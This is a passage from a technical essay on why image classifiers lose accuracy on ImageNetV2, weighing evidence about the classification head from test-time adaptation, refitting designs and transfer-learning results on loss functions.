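| ViT-B/16, ImageNetV2 | 75.5 | 72.4 | 75.5 |

On the artistic renditions, the best method raises accuracy by almost 10 points for ResNet-50 and 7 for ViT-B/16. On ImageNetV2, no method raises accuracy by more than 0.02 points, and most reduce it slightly.

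One of the methods, *NEO* (2025), bears directly on the head because it re-centres the embeddings. Subtracting a fixed vector a from every embedding changes the score of class c to

w_c · (h(x) − a) + b_c = w_c · h(x) + (b_c − w_c · a)

This has the same effect as giving the head new biases. For ResNet-50, it adds 2.8 points on ImageNet-R but only 0.02 on ImageNetV2, so a common shift of all the embeddings, like the first one in the terrier example, probably doesn't cause the accuracy gap.

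The head could still have wrong boundaries for particular pairs of classes. An adaptation method cannot directly detect this without labels, and many of the methods change the encoder rather than the head. The failure of these methods is evidence against a simple shift, but not against every version of the hypothesis that the head is the weak part.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, tested ways to adapt zero-shot classifiers, whose head consists of phrase embeddings. One method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), changes the head separately for each test image. It creates altered copies of the image, selects those the model classifies confidently, and adjusts the phrases to make the average answer across them more decisive. For a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, TPT raised accuracy from 58.2% to 60.7% on the original ImageNet set and from 51.5% to 54.9% on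 ImageNetV2, so the gap shrank only from 6.6 to 5.9 points. For SigLIP, the gap shrank from 7.3 to 7.2 points.

Adapting the head raised accuracy by similar amounts on the old and new images. If the old head had fit the old images well and the new ones badly, adapting it should have helped mainly on the new ones. Across all 13 variants that Sheng and colleagues tested on this CLIP model, the accuracy gap between the two sets ranged from 5.9 to 8.1 points. The method with the largest gap, ECALP, links each test image to others it has already processed, so it may benefit from the old set's 50 images per class.

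The choice of head seems to make some difference, since PEcore loses less accuracy with a zero-shot head than with a trained probe. But the zero-shot head, which was not fitted to ImageNet's training photographs, still loses two thirds as much accuracy as the probe, so poor boundaries learned from those photographs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What a refit on ImageNetV2 would need

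Fitting a new head on ImageNetV2 would directly test whether the original head is the weak part, but the dataset has only ten images per class. One could fit the head on nine images from each class, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until every image had served as a test image. Each fit would use 9,000 images instead of 1.2 million, though, and a ResNet-50 head has about two million weights. The new head might well do worse than the original simply for lack of data.

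A head fitted on the new images should be compared with one fitted on nine images per class from the old validation set. Suppose the head fitted on old images scores 60% on unused old images and 50% on new ones, while the head fitted on new images scores 52% on unused new ones. Refitting on new images would then recover 2 points of the 10-point gap, leaving 8. Comparing the new head with the original instead could obscure this gain, because fitting on a smaller sample could lower accuracy by much more than 2 points.

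It would also help to limit how much the head changes, either by keeping the original weights and refitting only the 1,000 biases or by penalising the new head for moving far from the old one. Adding the new images to the original training set would do little unless they had extra weight, because they would make up less than 1% of the total. The three versions of ImageNetV2 together provide about 20 images per class, but the images outside the MatchedFrequency version are easier than those in it.

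Some labels are also wrong. A head fitted to mislabelled images can learn the habits that produced the errors and score higher without recognising objects any better. If about 12% of the new labels are wrong, and refitting raised the share of them that the head repeats from 16% to 41% (one estimate of the rate for ResNet-50 on the old set), measured accuracy would rise by 0.12 × 25, or 3 points, even if the head did no better on the correctly labelled images.

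The same could happen with images that show several objects. If photographs of a desk, a keyboard and a mouse are usually labeled "computer mouse" in ImageNetV2, a new head could learn to predict that label, even though all three are valid. Measuring multi-label accuracy only on held-out images whose labels reviewers have confirmed would remove most of this false gain.

Another check, which needs no fitting, is to count how often the classifier predicts each class. ImageNetV2 has exactly ten images of each class, so a head with misplaced boundaries should predict some classes far too often and their closest rivals too rarely. If this imbalance were no greater than on the old test set, misplaced boundaries would be a less likely cause of the accuracy loss. A greater imbalance could also come from wrong labels or images with several objects.

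### New heads for new tasks

Good results on other tasks are weak evidence that an embedding holds up on ImageNetV2. In a typical transfer study, researchers freeze an encoder, fit a new head on labelled photographs of birds or cars, for example, and test it on more photographs of the same kind. The new head can use features that the ImageNet head ignores and place its boundaries to suit the new photographs. Researchers test on ImageNetV2 with the original head, so accuracy there depends on whether the original boundaries still work. An encoder could therefore transfer well and have a large accuracy gap on ImageNetV2, even if the old head caused the whole gap.

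Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are. In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse a two-layer network after one training step. They find that images of an unseen class form a tighter cluster when the class resembles the training classes. Two unseen classes are easy to separate if they resemble different training classes, but harder if both resemble the same one. In experiments on real images, adding related classes to the training set improved clustering, while adding unrelated ones didn't.

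ImageNetV2 has the same classes as the training set, so by this account its embeddings should cluster well. But the theory measures clustering by class averages, while top-1 accuracy falls because of individual images near a decision boundary. A class could keep a clear centre even if more of its images crossed into a neighbouring class.

Accuracy on ImageNet can improve while the embedding becomes less useful for other tasks. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues compared nine loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each, froze the encoders and fitted new heads for eight other datasets. The table shows five of the losses, with accuracies in percent. The last column gives the average over the eight datasets when the whole network is trained on the new task.

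| Loss | ImageNet top-1 | Food, new head | Cars, new head | Pets, new head | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the usual one) | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

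Training with cosine softmax, which scores classes by the angle between embedding and weights, raises ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points but lowers accuracy at classifying car models with a new linear head by almost 24 points. k-NN accuracy on cars also falls, from 28.9% to 19.0%, and k-NN uses no linear head, so the new head didn't cause the drop.

Kornblith and colleagues attribute this to how the losses arrange the embeddings. All the losses that improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the classes more, by making the embeddings of images in the same class more alike. This helps the original head, but it removes differences within a class that another task may need. A network that gives all sports cars nearly identical embeddings can still recognise a sports car, but a new head will be less able to distinguish one model of sports car from another. The losses changed mainly the last few layers,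 which helps explain why retraining the whole network nearly eliminates the differences between losses in accuracy on new tasks.

The Pets dataset is a partial exception, since label smoothing and sigmoid do slightly better there than ordinary softmax. Its classes are cat and dog breeds, many of which are also in ImageNet, so training on ImageNet largely preserved the differences needed to tell them apart.

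The transfer scores would predict these networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 poorly. If the networks follow the usual trend line, the one trained with cosine softmax should score about 1 point higher there than the one trained with ordinary softmax, even though it did much worse on cars and food.
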